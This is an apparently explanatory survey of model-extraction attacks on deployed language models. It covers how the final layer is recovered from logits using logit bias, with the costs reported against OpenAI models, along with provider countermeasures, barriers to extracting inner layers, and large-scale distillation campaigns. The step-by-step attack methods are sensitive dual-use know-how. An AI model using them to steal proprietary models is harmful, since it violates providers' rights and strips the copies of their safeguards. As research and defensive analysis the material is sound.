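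To check the recovered matrices, the team chose the M that best aligned each one with the true W. The remaining error was between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴ per weight, compared with about 2 × 10⁻² for a randomly initialised model. This confirms that the attack finds the right space of logits, but the alignment uses the true weights, which an attacker would not have.

The singular values can also reveal which kind of *normalisation* a model applies to its hidden vector just before W. LayerNorm, a common kind, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension. It then usually adds a fixed bias, which hides the missing dimension. Subtracting the average response over all prompts cancels the bias, so the number of large singular values falls by one. With the alternative, RMSNorm, the number does not fall. This test correctly indicated that two of OpenAI's older models used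 LayerNorm.

### From a few log-probabilities to a full logit vector

Carlini and colleagues rebuilt full logit vectors from the top five log-probabilities returned by OpenAI's API by adding a bias to chosen logits, as described in the first section. They kept one token in every answer as a reference, so each query revealed four new logits. They compared this method with attacks on more restricted APIs.

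| What the API returns | Precision of the recovered logits | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities | 23 bits | 0.25 |
| Top log-probability only | 6.1 bits | 1 |
| Top token, without a number | 18 bits | 3.7 |

In principle, an attacker can recover another token's probability even if the API returns only the top token's log-probability. Suppose token t has a probability of 0.1 and is not the top token. Lowering its logit by 1 raises the top token's log-probability by 0.065, because the other tokens gain the probability that t loses. The size of the rise depends only on t's probability, so the attacker can calculate that probability from the rise. For a token with a probability of one in a million, however, the rise is only about 0.0000006, which is why the method has low precision.

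Without log-probabilities, the attacker can look for the smallest bias that makes a token the top choice. That bias equals the gap between the token's logit and the original top token's logit.

### OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of the company's models that were available on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions but asked the team not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

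| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of the dimension | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the dimension takes fewer queries than recovering all of W because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens per prompt, not of the whole vocabulary. The team recovered all of W for ada and babbage. After alignment, the error was 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ada, using fewer than 20 million queries, and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for babbage, using fewer than 40 million.

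The paper is inconsistent about the other three models. According to its text, the attack on the whole layer worked for all five models, but its results table marks the attack on these three as not attempted, to protect the weights, and gives only estimated costs. The abstract also claims full matrices only for ada and babbage, so two is the safer count. Even so, these were the first precise weights anyone had taken from a deployed transformer.

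### An independent estimate for GPT-3.5

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* describes the same weakness, which Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The API gave slightly different answers to the same query, as if several copies of the model were running on different hardware. The team told these copies apart by the gap between the top two log-probabilities, which doesn't change when a bias is added to other tokens.

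The singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson's team guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096, because designers tend to choose powers of two and corrupted answers could only make the estimate too high. The argument about corrupted answers is sound, but the one about powers of two is weaker, since babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536 and two of the four LLaMA models have hidden dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656. The team also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, based on the usual relation between a model's width and its size.

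They were more interested in holding providers to account than in theft. The space of possible logits is practically unique to each model, and it changes when W changes. If a model's answers change but this space doesn't, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only other layers. Comparing the spaces of two models could also show that a company is selling access to somebody else's open model.

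### How providers responded

Carlini and colleagues had thought of the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on production services. They informed the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted queries that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

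Users soon noticed the change. According to *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, logit bias stopped affecting the list of top log-probabilities around 4 March. The list had grown from five tokens to 20, but users could no longer use a bias to bring an unlikely token into it and read that token's log-probability.

Carlini's team also considered changing the models. A provider could insert a nonlinear function between two large output layers, which would prevent the attack but require a lot of extra computation. Another option, which needs less computation, is to add columns to W after training and multiply them by random noise. With suitably small columns, GPT-2 Small behaved almost as before but appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. This disguises the width, but the attacker can still recover a space that contains the real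 one.

### Narrowing down the unknown matrix

An attacker can in principle narrow down M because the hidden vectors are constrained. Normalisation gives them all almost the same length before the model applies a fixed scale and bias, so they start on a sphere. The scale and W stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, and the logits lie on its surface. An attacker who finds the ellipsoid learns how the last layer stretches the sphere in each direction. A rotation remains unknown, and it has about half as many free numbers as M.

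Finding the ellipsoid takes many more answers than finding the space it lies in. Five points determine an ellipse in two dimensions, but an ellipsoid in d dimensions takes d(d + 3)/2 points, or about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) estimates what these answers would cost at OpenAI's September 2025 prices.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Answers needed | Estimated cost |
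|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Each answer must include about d log-probabilities, where d is the hidden dimension, so doubling d multiplies the cost by at least eight. These estimates assume that a user can still obtain any token's log-probability by adding a bias. The cost would be higher under OpenAI's March 2024 restriction.

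The computing time grows even faster, because fitting an ellipsoid takes time proportional to d⁶. Doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64. Extrapolating from timings for up to 256 dimensions, they estimated very roughly that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years. They know of no faster method but haven't proved that none exists. They suggest that this difficulty could help verify where an answer came from, because someone who holds the true ellipsoid can check whether the model produced it, while an outsider would struggle to fake an answer that passes the check.

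Rounded weights might also make it possible to determine M. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so each weight can take only a small set of values. The true matrix is probably the only one that fits the logits and consists entirely of such values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, but Carlini and colleagues point out that particular cases may be easier.

### Rankings and rounded logits

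An API that hides probabilities but shows the order of the tokens also leaks some information. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, studied an API that ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least likely. Tokens with similar rows in W tend to rise and fall together, so their ranks are correlated across prompts. They treated the ranks as if they were logits and applied the same singular value decomposition.

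On a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, this approximated the space spanned by W's columns, and the approximation improved with more rankings. The theory assumes that the hidden vectors follow a bell-shaped distribution and that every token's logit varies by about the same amount. The real hidden vectors fitted the first assumption only roughly, and more data would not remove the resulting error.

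A list of 20 tokens is far too short for this attack. For the Pythia model, the recovered matrix matched the real one better than a closely related model's matrix did only when the API ranked about 16,000 tokens or more. But a service that lets users ban tokens reveals longer rankings indirectly, because a user can ban the top token, see which one replaces it, and repeat. Carlini's team had proposed such a ban list as a safe replacement for the logit bias. It would still hinder the attack considerably, since the user needs one query for every place in the ranking.

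*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, shows how to infer the number format of a model's logits, though none of its weights, from 20 log-probabilities. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits might be 18.125, 17.375 and 16.25. Softmax shifts them all by the same amount, so adding the right constant to the log-probabilities returns them to multiples of 0.125. Logits computed at 32-bit precision would almost never fit this spacing, whatever the constant. By searching for such a constant, Zhang's team inferred that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 produced logits in BF16, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32 bits.

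### Access in late 2026

Providers have become less willing to return log-probabilities. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI as the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a few models. That may be too strong, since Zhang and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0.

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference recent enough to use gpt-6.2-astra in its example, the supported settings differ between models, particularly for newer *reasoning models*, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message from several GPT-5 models stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, but the user still received some from GPT-5.1. A user-made table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*,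 lists reasoning models as generally accepting no sampling settings.

Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, and a provider can change its API at any time. Still, the posts suggest that the cheap attacks of early 2024, which needed both log-probabilities and an effective logit bias, would not work in the same form on OpenAI's newer reasoning models. Any model whose last layer has this shape still has the bottleneck.

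### Why the method stops at one layer

The attack works because the logits are a linear function of a much shorter vector. Applying a nonlinear function to the outputs destroys this linear structure. Suppose a layer turns a single number t into the pair (t, −t). All its outputs lie on one line through the origin, so a matrix of them has one nonzero singular value. If the layer then applies a ReLU to both entries, t = 1 gives (1, 0) and t = −1 gives (0, 1). No line through the origin contains both outputs, so the matrix now has two nonzero singular values.

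An attacker who has recovered the last layer can calculate the hidden vector for any prompt, up to the unknown matrix. But that vector combines the effects of all the earlier layers, and the decomposition can't separate them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

Golowich and colleagues found a similar pattern beyond the next token. They tabulated a model's logits for many prompts, each followed by many possible continuations, and found that relatively few dimensions were enough to approximate the whole table. They could also generate a plausible answer to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated prompts. This pattern does not follow from the softmax bottleneck, and it describes the model's behaviour without revealing the weights of any inner layer.

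The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, W has about 262 million entries, or 0.4% of the model's weights.

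## Why no one has recovered all the weights of a large transformer

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why earlier extraction attacks did not scale to production language models. These models take tokens as inputs, use activations other than ReLU, contain attention, normalisation and residual connections, are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted before, and give outputs with limited precision. The list does not include the output softmax, which people often say keeps the weights safe because it cannot be inverted. The softmax is a poor reason to think the weights are safe, since an attacker who sees log-probabilities can undo it up to one constant per prompt.

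Later attacks on isolated blocks have dealt with the activations. No number of queries would overcome some of the remaining obstacles. Others could be overcome with enough resources, and some exist only because a provider chose to reveal less. The two most serious, token inputs and the mixing of layers, don't fit into any of these groups. Nobody has proved that they are insurmountable, but no published method overcomes them, even with unlimited resources. Size is not the first difficulty, since none of the attacks described so far has recovered an inner layer of even a small transformer from text prompts alone.

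### Prompts come in whole tokens

The attacks on inner layers change the input slightly and measure how the output responds. A user can't do this with a language model, because the model replaces each token with a fixed vector from a table, the token's *embedding*. The user can choose any vector in the table but none in between. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues call finite differences (the slopes and second differences used throughout the earlier attacks) intractable.

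Suppose a model consists of one neuron, a · ReLU(x − t), and has three tokens with embeddings 0.2, 1.0 and 1.7. The attacker tries all three and gets 0, 0 and 0.6. These outputs fit a = 1 and t = 1.1, but they also fit a = 2 and t = 1.4, or a = 6 and t = 1.6. A query at x = 1.5 would distinguish these three candidates, because the outputs would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but no token has that embedding. This example assumes the attacker knows the embeddings, but in a real model the attacker has to recover those too.

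All three versions of the neuron are perfect copies because they give the same output on every input a user can send. Discrete inputs can therefore make the exact weights harder to determine, while also allowing more sets of weights to count as perfect copies.

A real model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens, but the attacker lacks control over how the corresponding internal vectors are arranged. An attacker could try to make a small change by replacing one token in a prompt of a thousand. If an attention head weighted all the tokens about equally, its output would move by roughly a thousandth of the difference between the two tokens' contributions. But the attacker wouldn't know the direction of the step, and couldn't halve it or take the same step backwards, as a second difference requires.

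Models that accept images allow somewhat finer control over the input, but pixel values are also discrete, and their effect still passes through the whole model.

### An internal vector without fixed axes

The attack on the last layer recovers the output projection matrix only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can completely remove this ambiguity if the model has *residual connections*, which add a layer's output to its input. In a transformer, every layer therefore takes its input from one running vector and adds its output to it. If someone rotated that vector and adjusted the layers' matrices to match, the model's outputs would stay the same.

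Suppose the running vector has two entries, (3, 4), and a neuron's weights are (1, 2), so its input is 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn changes the vector to (−4, 3) and the weights to (−2, 1), but the input is still (−2)·(−4) + 1·3 = 11. The vector's length is 5 in both cases, so normalisation divides by the same number.

Queries cannot, even in principle, distinguish a model's original weights from rotated versions of them. This does not hinder an attacker who wants a working copy, because every rotated version works equally well. The same is true when queries cannot identify an attention head's separate parameters.

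### Layers that cannot be removed one at a time

Attackers dismantle a ReLU network layer by layer, starting with the first. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* states the conditions for this, which include a fully connected network without residual connections. A typical transformer block, by contrast, computes

a = x + attention(norm(x))

y = a + feed-forward(norm(a))

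After 80 blocks, the running vector is the sum of the token's embedding and 160 layer outputs. An attacker who has recovered the last layer can calculate this sum, up to the unknown matrix, but cannot separate it into its 161 terms. Changing the prompt usually changes nearly all of the terms at once.

An attacker who can query a single block can remove the effect of its residual connection. The block returns x + g(x), and the attacker chose x, so subtracting x leaves g(x). Hasan and Vassilev also point out that the second derivative of x is zero, so it adds nothing to the curvature that their attack measures.

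Normalisation adds to the difficulty. In its simplest form, it divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the attacker raises the first entry to 4, the result is about (0.71, 0.71), so changing one entry changes both. The output also follows a curve as the input changes. Hasan and Vassilev show that an attacker who sends inputs in before normalisation would measure its curvature mixed with that of the feed-forward network. Their experiments avoid this by sending inputs in after normalisation.

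Normalisation would also prevent a measurement that the attack on gated blocks needs. To separate the length of a gate's weight vector from the strength of the value it multiplies, Shi and Fu send some inputs with entries typically about 0.04 and others with entries about 30. This would not work if the inputs were normalised first, because (0.03, 0.04) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8).

Attention also mixes the positions in a prompt. Bhattamishra and colleagues recovered a single attention head from queries, but only by sending it vectors of their choice. They write that their somewhat simplified setting has no immediate implications. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends this theoretical work to several heads.

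Recovering the weights becomes much easier when the values between layers are visible. If a linear layer with two inputs returns 3 for (1, 0) and 7 for (1, 1), its weights must be 3 and 4. Recovering the weights of a layer with n inputs takes n input-output pairs with linearly independent inputs, however deep in the network the layer is.

*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes such an attack on cryptographic protocols that expose a transformer's intermediate values in shuffled order. The attacker collects vectors that are almost the same, uses their similarity to undo the differences between the shuffles, and solves for the weights one layer at a time. The recovered rows and columns are still in an unknown order, but the next layer uses the same order, so the copy works. The attack needs at least four times as many queries as the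 model's width, or only 16,384 for a width of 4,096. This is good evidence that a transformer's inner weights are not hard to solve for with access to its intermediate values, and that the lack of this access is their main protection.

### Two or three digits

The experiments on small ReLU networks mostly used 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Language models commonly run in the 16-bit format BF16, which keeps two or three. Low precision limits how well an attacker can measure curvature, because small steps magnify rounding errors and large steps no longer measure the curvature at one point. Hasan and Vassilev's bound on the total error has the form

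error ≤ A · h² + B · τ / h²

where h is the step, τ is the largest rounding error in an output, and A and B depend on the network and the measurement. As an illustration, set A and B to 1. The best step is then the fourth root of τ, and the bound becomes 2√τ. The next table applies this to outputs slightly above 1.

| Number format | Gap between neighbouring numbers | Best error bound |
|---|---|---|
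| 64-bit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00000002 |
| 32-bit | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0005 |
| BF16 | 0.008 | 0.125 |

The second derivative of SiLU peaks at 0.5, so an error of 0.125 would hide most of the differences between neurons. The table also includes only the error from rounding the final output, whereas a real model rounds at every step.

Low precision weakens these attacks but doesn't rule them out. Shi and Fu's median error was below 5% on a BF16 block, though few recovered weights matched exactly. Errors would probably grow over many layers. According to the 2023 sign-recovery paper, considerably deeper networks might need more than 64-bit precision, but the requirement should grow only polynomially with the network's size.

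### Answers that vary between runs

A production model may give slightly different probabilities when it receives the same prompt twice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to rounding during addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, BF16 can represent only even integers between 256 and 512, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258.

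The order of addition depends on how the server divides up the work. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify a model's outputs despite this variation, reports that the order often changes with the number of requests processed together, and so with how busy the server is. *Mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, can also vary because other users' requests can affect which of these networks process a token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities for different models, batch sizes and processors.

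An attacker who measures tiny differences in a model's answers has to average out the random variation in them. If answers vary randomly by about 0.01, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to about 0.001, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.0001. Each extra digit of precision takes 100 times as many queries. Enough queries can overcome this obstacle, provided that the variation is random and doesn't push the average in one direction.

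The variation in outputs is also partly the provider's choice. *DiFR* cites work showing that software can remove much of it on fixed hardware by doing the arithmetic in the same way for every batch size. This would help both users who want reproducible answers and attackers.

### What the provider shows

If an interface returns only text, or text with a few log-probabilities, an attacker needs more queries for each measurement. A provider can impose or lift this restriction without changing the model. Carlini and colleagues doubt that providers can hide the logits completely in the long run, because users want them and attackers can infer them in other ways. For example, they suggest that an attacker with unrestricted control over a model's sampling settings could work out logits over a series of queries.

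They also considered limiting how many logit-bias queries a user could make about any one prompt, since their attack needs at least as many logits per prompt as the hidden dimension. But the limit itself could reveal the hidden dimension. The provider would also have to track queries across all accounts, since one attacker could use many, and this tracking would create privacy risks.

Even complete logits would not let an attacker choose an inner block's inputs or see its outputs, though.

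### Two illustrative calculations

The first calculation concerns the cost of measuring curvature in a wide model. Hasan and Vassilev's method takes 2d² + 1 queries at each probe point, where d is the number of inputs to the block. For d = 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model, this is

2 · 12,288² + 1 = 301,989,889

or about 3.0 × 10⁸ queries per probe point, if an attacker could query a block at all. At 10 milliseconds per query, one after another, they would take 35 days.

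Cost alone would not stop a well-funded attacker. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 would take up to 400 million queries and cost $8,000, or about $0.00002 per query. At that rate, the 3.0 × 10⁸ queries for one probe point would cost about $6,000, and one probe point in each of 96 blocks would cost about $580,000. These prices are hypothetical because no provider is known to sell queries to a single block. The query count is also not a minimum, since Shi and Fu avoided most of the work for a smaller model by measuring curvature only in selected directions.

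The second calculation counts information. Suppose a model has 10¹¹ weights of 16 bits each, and that they are incompressible, meaning that no shorter description determines them. Recovering them exactly takes 1.6 × 10¹² bits. If each response is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, it carries at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least

1.6 × 10¹² / 16.6 ≈ 10¹¹

responses, or about one per weight. An answer of a thousand tokens counts as a thousand responses, so this would be about 100 million long answers. Ordinary text is fairly predictable and carries much less than 16.6 bits per token, which would raise the number. Storing the weights in 4 bits would cut it to a quarter, and returning log-probabilities with each token could reduce it further.

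This figure sets no limit on a functional copy. A network with a billion random weights might still give the same answer to every prompt, and one line of code would copy it. Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, and even more are close enough if the copy may make small errors. The attacker can also start with another trained model and learn only the differences from the target. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, make a related point about classifiers. A label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which limits what one response can reveal but does not show how many responses an attacker needs to recover the parameters.

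### Extraction with inside help

The same paper, a working draft, shows how much an attack can depend on information that a real attacker wouldn't have. Biswas and colleagues studied small, fully connected classifiers, using the code from the label-only attack on a network with 832 hidden neurons. The attacker is supposed to see only labels, but six steps of the code read other information too.

| Step | What the program read |
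|---|---|
| Finding the decision boundary | The gap between the target's logits |
| Locating the boundary precisely | Exact gradients of the logits |
| Grouping bends by neuron | Hidden activations |
| Starting on a deeper layer | The true weights of the earlier layers |
| Scaling and checking a recovered neuron | That neuron's true weights |
| Finding signs | True weights and biases |

With only the first kind of access removed, the program accepted directions for 24 neurons instead of 142 on a ReLU network with 256 hidden neurons. The two runs used different random searches, and Biswas and colleagues stress that the comparison tests one implementation and doesn't show that the step is impossible with labels alone.

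They then built complete copies by estimating the biases, fitting an output layer to the target's labels and training the missing parts. Two of the targets had 832 hidden neurons and were trained on CIFAR-10. One used ReLU and the other used Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero.

| | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Directions accepted | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 |
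| Signs correct, averaged over layers | 53% | 54% |
| Agreement with the target on pictures | 56.4% | 58.3% |
| The same, for a distilled copy | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| Agreement on artificial inputs | 33.7% | 33.8% |

Even with 97% of the directions, the second copy disagreed with its target on about two in five pictures. The signs were little better than guesses, and a direction does not include a neuron's bias or the size of its weights. The count of 807 is also generous, because for this network the program accepted a direction if it was close enough to the true one, and an attacker could not check how close it was. The advantage over distillation is hard to interpret because the distilled copy did not have the same inside information.

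On easier, synthetic tasks, the copies agreed with their targets almost perfectly even when the recovered weights were poor. When the team stopped the sign-finding step from reading the true weights, the share of correct signs fell from 69% to 46%, but the finished copies agreed with their targets on 99.7% of inputs on average. Most of this agreement came from fitting the output layer, which alone raised agreement from 14% to 100% for one network.

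These experiments show that succeeding at separate steps is not enough for a complete attack, even on a network with less than a thousandth of the weights of a small modern language model. They don't prove that attackers need inside help, since Ito, Miura and Todo extracted networks of up to 96 hidden neurons from labels alone.

### Assumptions that later fell

The best argument against relying on these obstacles is that attackers have repeatedly done without assumptions that once looked essential. In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov conceded that returning only labels would easily defeat their attack, but by 2024 another team had used a different method to recover weights from labels alone. The 2023 sign-recovery paper excluded smooth activations because they have no critical points, but by 2026 attackers could recover weights from networks with the smooth activations GELU and SiLU by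 measuring other properties of the output.

The need for small input changes may be another such assumption. The attack on the last layer already works with ordinary token prompts, because it relies on a pattern across thousands of answers and doesn't compare neighbouring inputs. An attack on the inner layers might exploit a similar pattern, though nobody has found one that separates the layers.

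This record is a limited guide to future attacks. Researchers removed the assumptions mostly one at a time, on small networks or isolated blocks, and sometimes needed far more queries to do so. Recovering one layer from labels took thousands of times as many queries per weight as the earlier attack on numerical outputs. An attacker would have to overcome several obstacles at once to extract a transformer behind a text interface, and some parts of it might almost never affect the answers, as with the persistent neurons in deep ReLU networks.

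The lack of a known attack does not prove that large transformers are secure against extraction. The hardness theorems rely on networks that contain a cipher, and no one has shown that trained transformers are similarly hard to extract.

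## Copying a large model's behaviour instead of its weights

An attacker can build a working substitute for a language model without its weights by sending it prompts, keeping the answers, and training another model to answer in the same way. This is called distillation, where the target is the *teacher* and the model being trained is the *student*. The student can have any architecture. It is often an existing model that already handles language well, so training only has to move its behaviour towards the teacher's. Whole-token prompts, residual connections and 16-bit arithmetic hinder attacks on the inner weights but not distillation. Because distillation recovers no weights to check, the attacker can judge the copy only by comparing its answers with the teacher's.

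### What one answer teaches

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training usually tries to reduce the cross-entropy,

L = −Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

where qᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and pᵢ the student's. The quickest way to reduce L is to change the student's logits in proportion to q − p, which here is (0.2, −0.1, −0.1). An attacker who sees the teacher's probabilities can calculate this correction from a single query.

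An attacker who sees only sampled text has to treat the token that appeared as if its probability were 1, which gives a different correction each time:

| Token in the answer | How often it appears | Correction to the student's logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.5, −0.3, −0.2 |
| Second | 20% | −0.5, 0.7, −0.2 |
| Third | 10% | −0.5, −0.3, 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.2, −0.1, −0.1 |

The average is the same as before, so a student trained on text alone reaches the same result if there is enough of it. But three answers in ten lower the first token's logit when it should rise. A service that always returns the most likely token reveals even less. It shows only that the first token has the highest probability, and a student trained on that alone would push the probability towards 1.

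The length of the answers partly makes up for this. A thousand-token answer gives the student a thousand corrections, and if it includes the reasoning, the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

### Agreement on the questions asked

Two common measures of the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities on a prompt are the *total variation distance*, ½ Σ|qᵢ − pᵢ|, and the *KL divergence*, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). Both are zero when the probabilities match. In the example they are 0.2 and about 0.085.

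Test scores are a poor substitute for either. Two models that each answer 60% of a test correctly may give the same answer to as few as 20% of the questions. Studies of distillation often report scores anyway, because a competitor cares about the student's abilities. For example, *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) trained students of 7 to 8 billion parameters on answers from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and judged them by their accuracy in mathematics and programming.

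How often a copy agrees with its target depends on the inputs. The image classifiers that Jagielski and colleagues distilled, for example, matched their target much less often on random inputs than on test images.

The gap arises because training corrects the student only on the prompts the attacker chose. If the teacher does something unusual on one prompt in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. A copy that gets every such prompt wrong can still agree with the teacher on 99.99% of prompts overall.

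Refusals are a likely example, because a student trained on a teacher's answers to programming questions may never see the teacher decline a dangerous request. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though it gave no measurements. This is plausible, but the student's developer could add its own safeguards afterwards.

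### A copy with a guarantee

Ordinary distillation doesn't guarantee that the student will be close to the teacher. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) proves such a guarantee for a simplified class of language models, again without recovering any weights.

Their definition uses a table with a column for every possible opening of a given length, called a *history*, and a row for every possible continuation, called a *future*. Each entry is the probability of that future after that history. A model has rank at most S if, for every history length, the table has S columns whose multiples can be added to produce all the others.

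One example is a model that writes only H and T. It secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability, then flips that coin repeatedly. One coin lands heads 80% of the time, the other 20%. The probability that the next flip is heads is 0.765 after the history HH and 0.235 after TT. After HT the evidence cancels out, and the probability is 0.5, halfway between those two values. The probability of any longer future after HT is also halfway between its probabilities after HH and TT, so the column for HT is half the column for HH plus half the column for TT. There are about a million histories of 20 flips, but two columns determine the rest.

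This is a small *hidden Markov model*, which moves between hidden states and emits a token from each. Liu and Moitra's theorem covers every model of rank S, including every hidden Markov model with S states.

In this setting, the attacker submits a history and receives one random continuation, drawn with the model's own probabilities. For each history length, the algorithm finds a few histories that represent the others and estimates how they are related. The copy then generates one token at a time, tracking only the weight of each stored history.

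Suppose the copy has written HT, which it represents as 0.5 of HH and 0.5 of TT, and then writes H. Heads was more likely after HH than after TT, so the weights become 0.765 on HHH and 0.235 on TTH. If the stored histories of length three are HHH and TTT, the copy expresses TTH as a combination of those two, giving weights of 0.81 on HHH and 0.19 on TTT. It can keep extending the sequence this way without another query.

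When the numbers are estimates, each step can enlarge their errors. An error that grows by 10% per token is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 tokens. Liu and Moitra's algorithm therefore corrects the estimate after each step by solving an optimisation problem to find the closest permissible distribution in KL divergence. This stops the errors from compounding.

With probability at least 1 − η, the copy's distribution over whole texts is within total variation distance η of the target's. The number of queries and the computing time are polynomial in the vocabulary size, the text length, S and 1/η. An earlier algorithm by Kakade and colleagues needed an extra condition that holds only in restricted cases.

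The theorem requires only sampled text, which is much less access than the attacks on the final layer need. A text API comes close to providing this if it leaves the model's probabilities unaltered and lets the user supply the beginning of an answer. However, the theorem is about low-rank models, which Liu and Moitra chose because transformers are too complicated to analyse in this way, and the rank S could be enormous for a real transformer.

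### Low rank in real models

The closest evidence from real language models is the pattern that Golowich and colleagues found across prompts and continuations. Their table has a row for each history and a column for each combination of a future and a possible next token. Its entries are logits instead of probabilities, which matters because a table can have low rank in one form and high rank in the other. They studied open models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo, Llama and Gemma. With about 10,000 histories, 10,000 futures and 50 likely tokens after each future, the largest tables had around five billion entries.

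None of the tables had exactly low rank. Their singular values shrank gradually, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^−α. The exponent α was slightly above 1/2 for most tables, and 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

If an attacker keeps the r largest directions, the squared error is the sum of i^−2α over the rest. When α is above 1/2, this sum stays finite even for an infinite table, so a fixed number of directions achieves any chosen relative accuracy, but below 1/2 the number must grow in proportion to the table. OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374 before training, so the pattern comes from what the model learned and not just from its architecture.

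But 0.536 is barely above the threshold. If an infinite table followed this law exactly, halving the remaining squared error would take about 15,000 times as many directions. The evidence that the law extends to all possible prompts is also indirect. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in tables with as little as a sixteenth of the entries, which makes the extrapolation reasonable but doesn't prove it.

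Golowich and colleagues also tested how well the pattern could be used to generate text from other prompts' logits. Over 15-token continuations of 50 prompts, the resulting probabilities were closer to the model's own than those from an earlier stage of its training, even when the other prompts were scrambled words. The method does not produce a copy of the model, because it queries the original for every new token. Finding the right combination of the other prompts' logits also required queries that contained the target prompt.

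If the table has rank exactly d, a simple machine can reproduce the model. The machine stores d numbers and multiplies them by one matrix to get the next token's logits. After each token, it updates the d numbers with another matrix that depends on the token and its position. In the same work, Golowich and colleagues proved that an attacker who can query next-token logits can learn such a machine in polynomial time, to within any chosen average total variation distance. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, random samples of text would not be enough in the worst case.

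The theorem requires exactly low rank, but the experiments found only approximately low rank, a case that Golowich and colleagues listed as an open question in October 2025. The machine might also be impractically large. With d = 500 and 100,000 tokens, the update matrices for a single position contain 25 billion numbers, over three times the number of parameters in OLMo-7b.

### The campaigns reported in 2026

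Distillation can be useful even without a theorem behind it, and in 2026 American AI companies accused competitors of doing it on a large scale. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google reported over 100,000 requests to its Gemini models in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, which cites NBC News.

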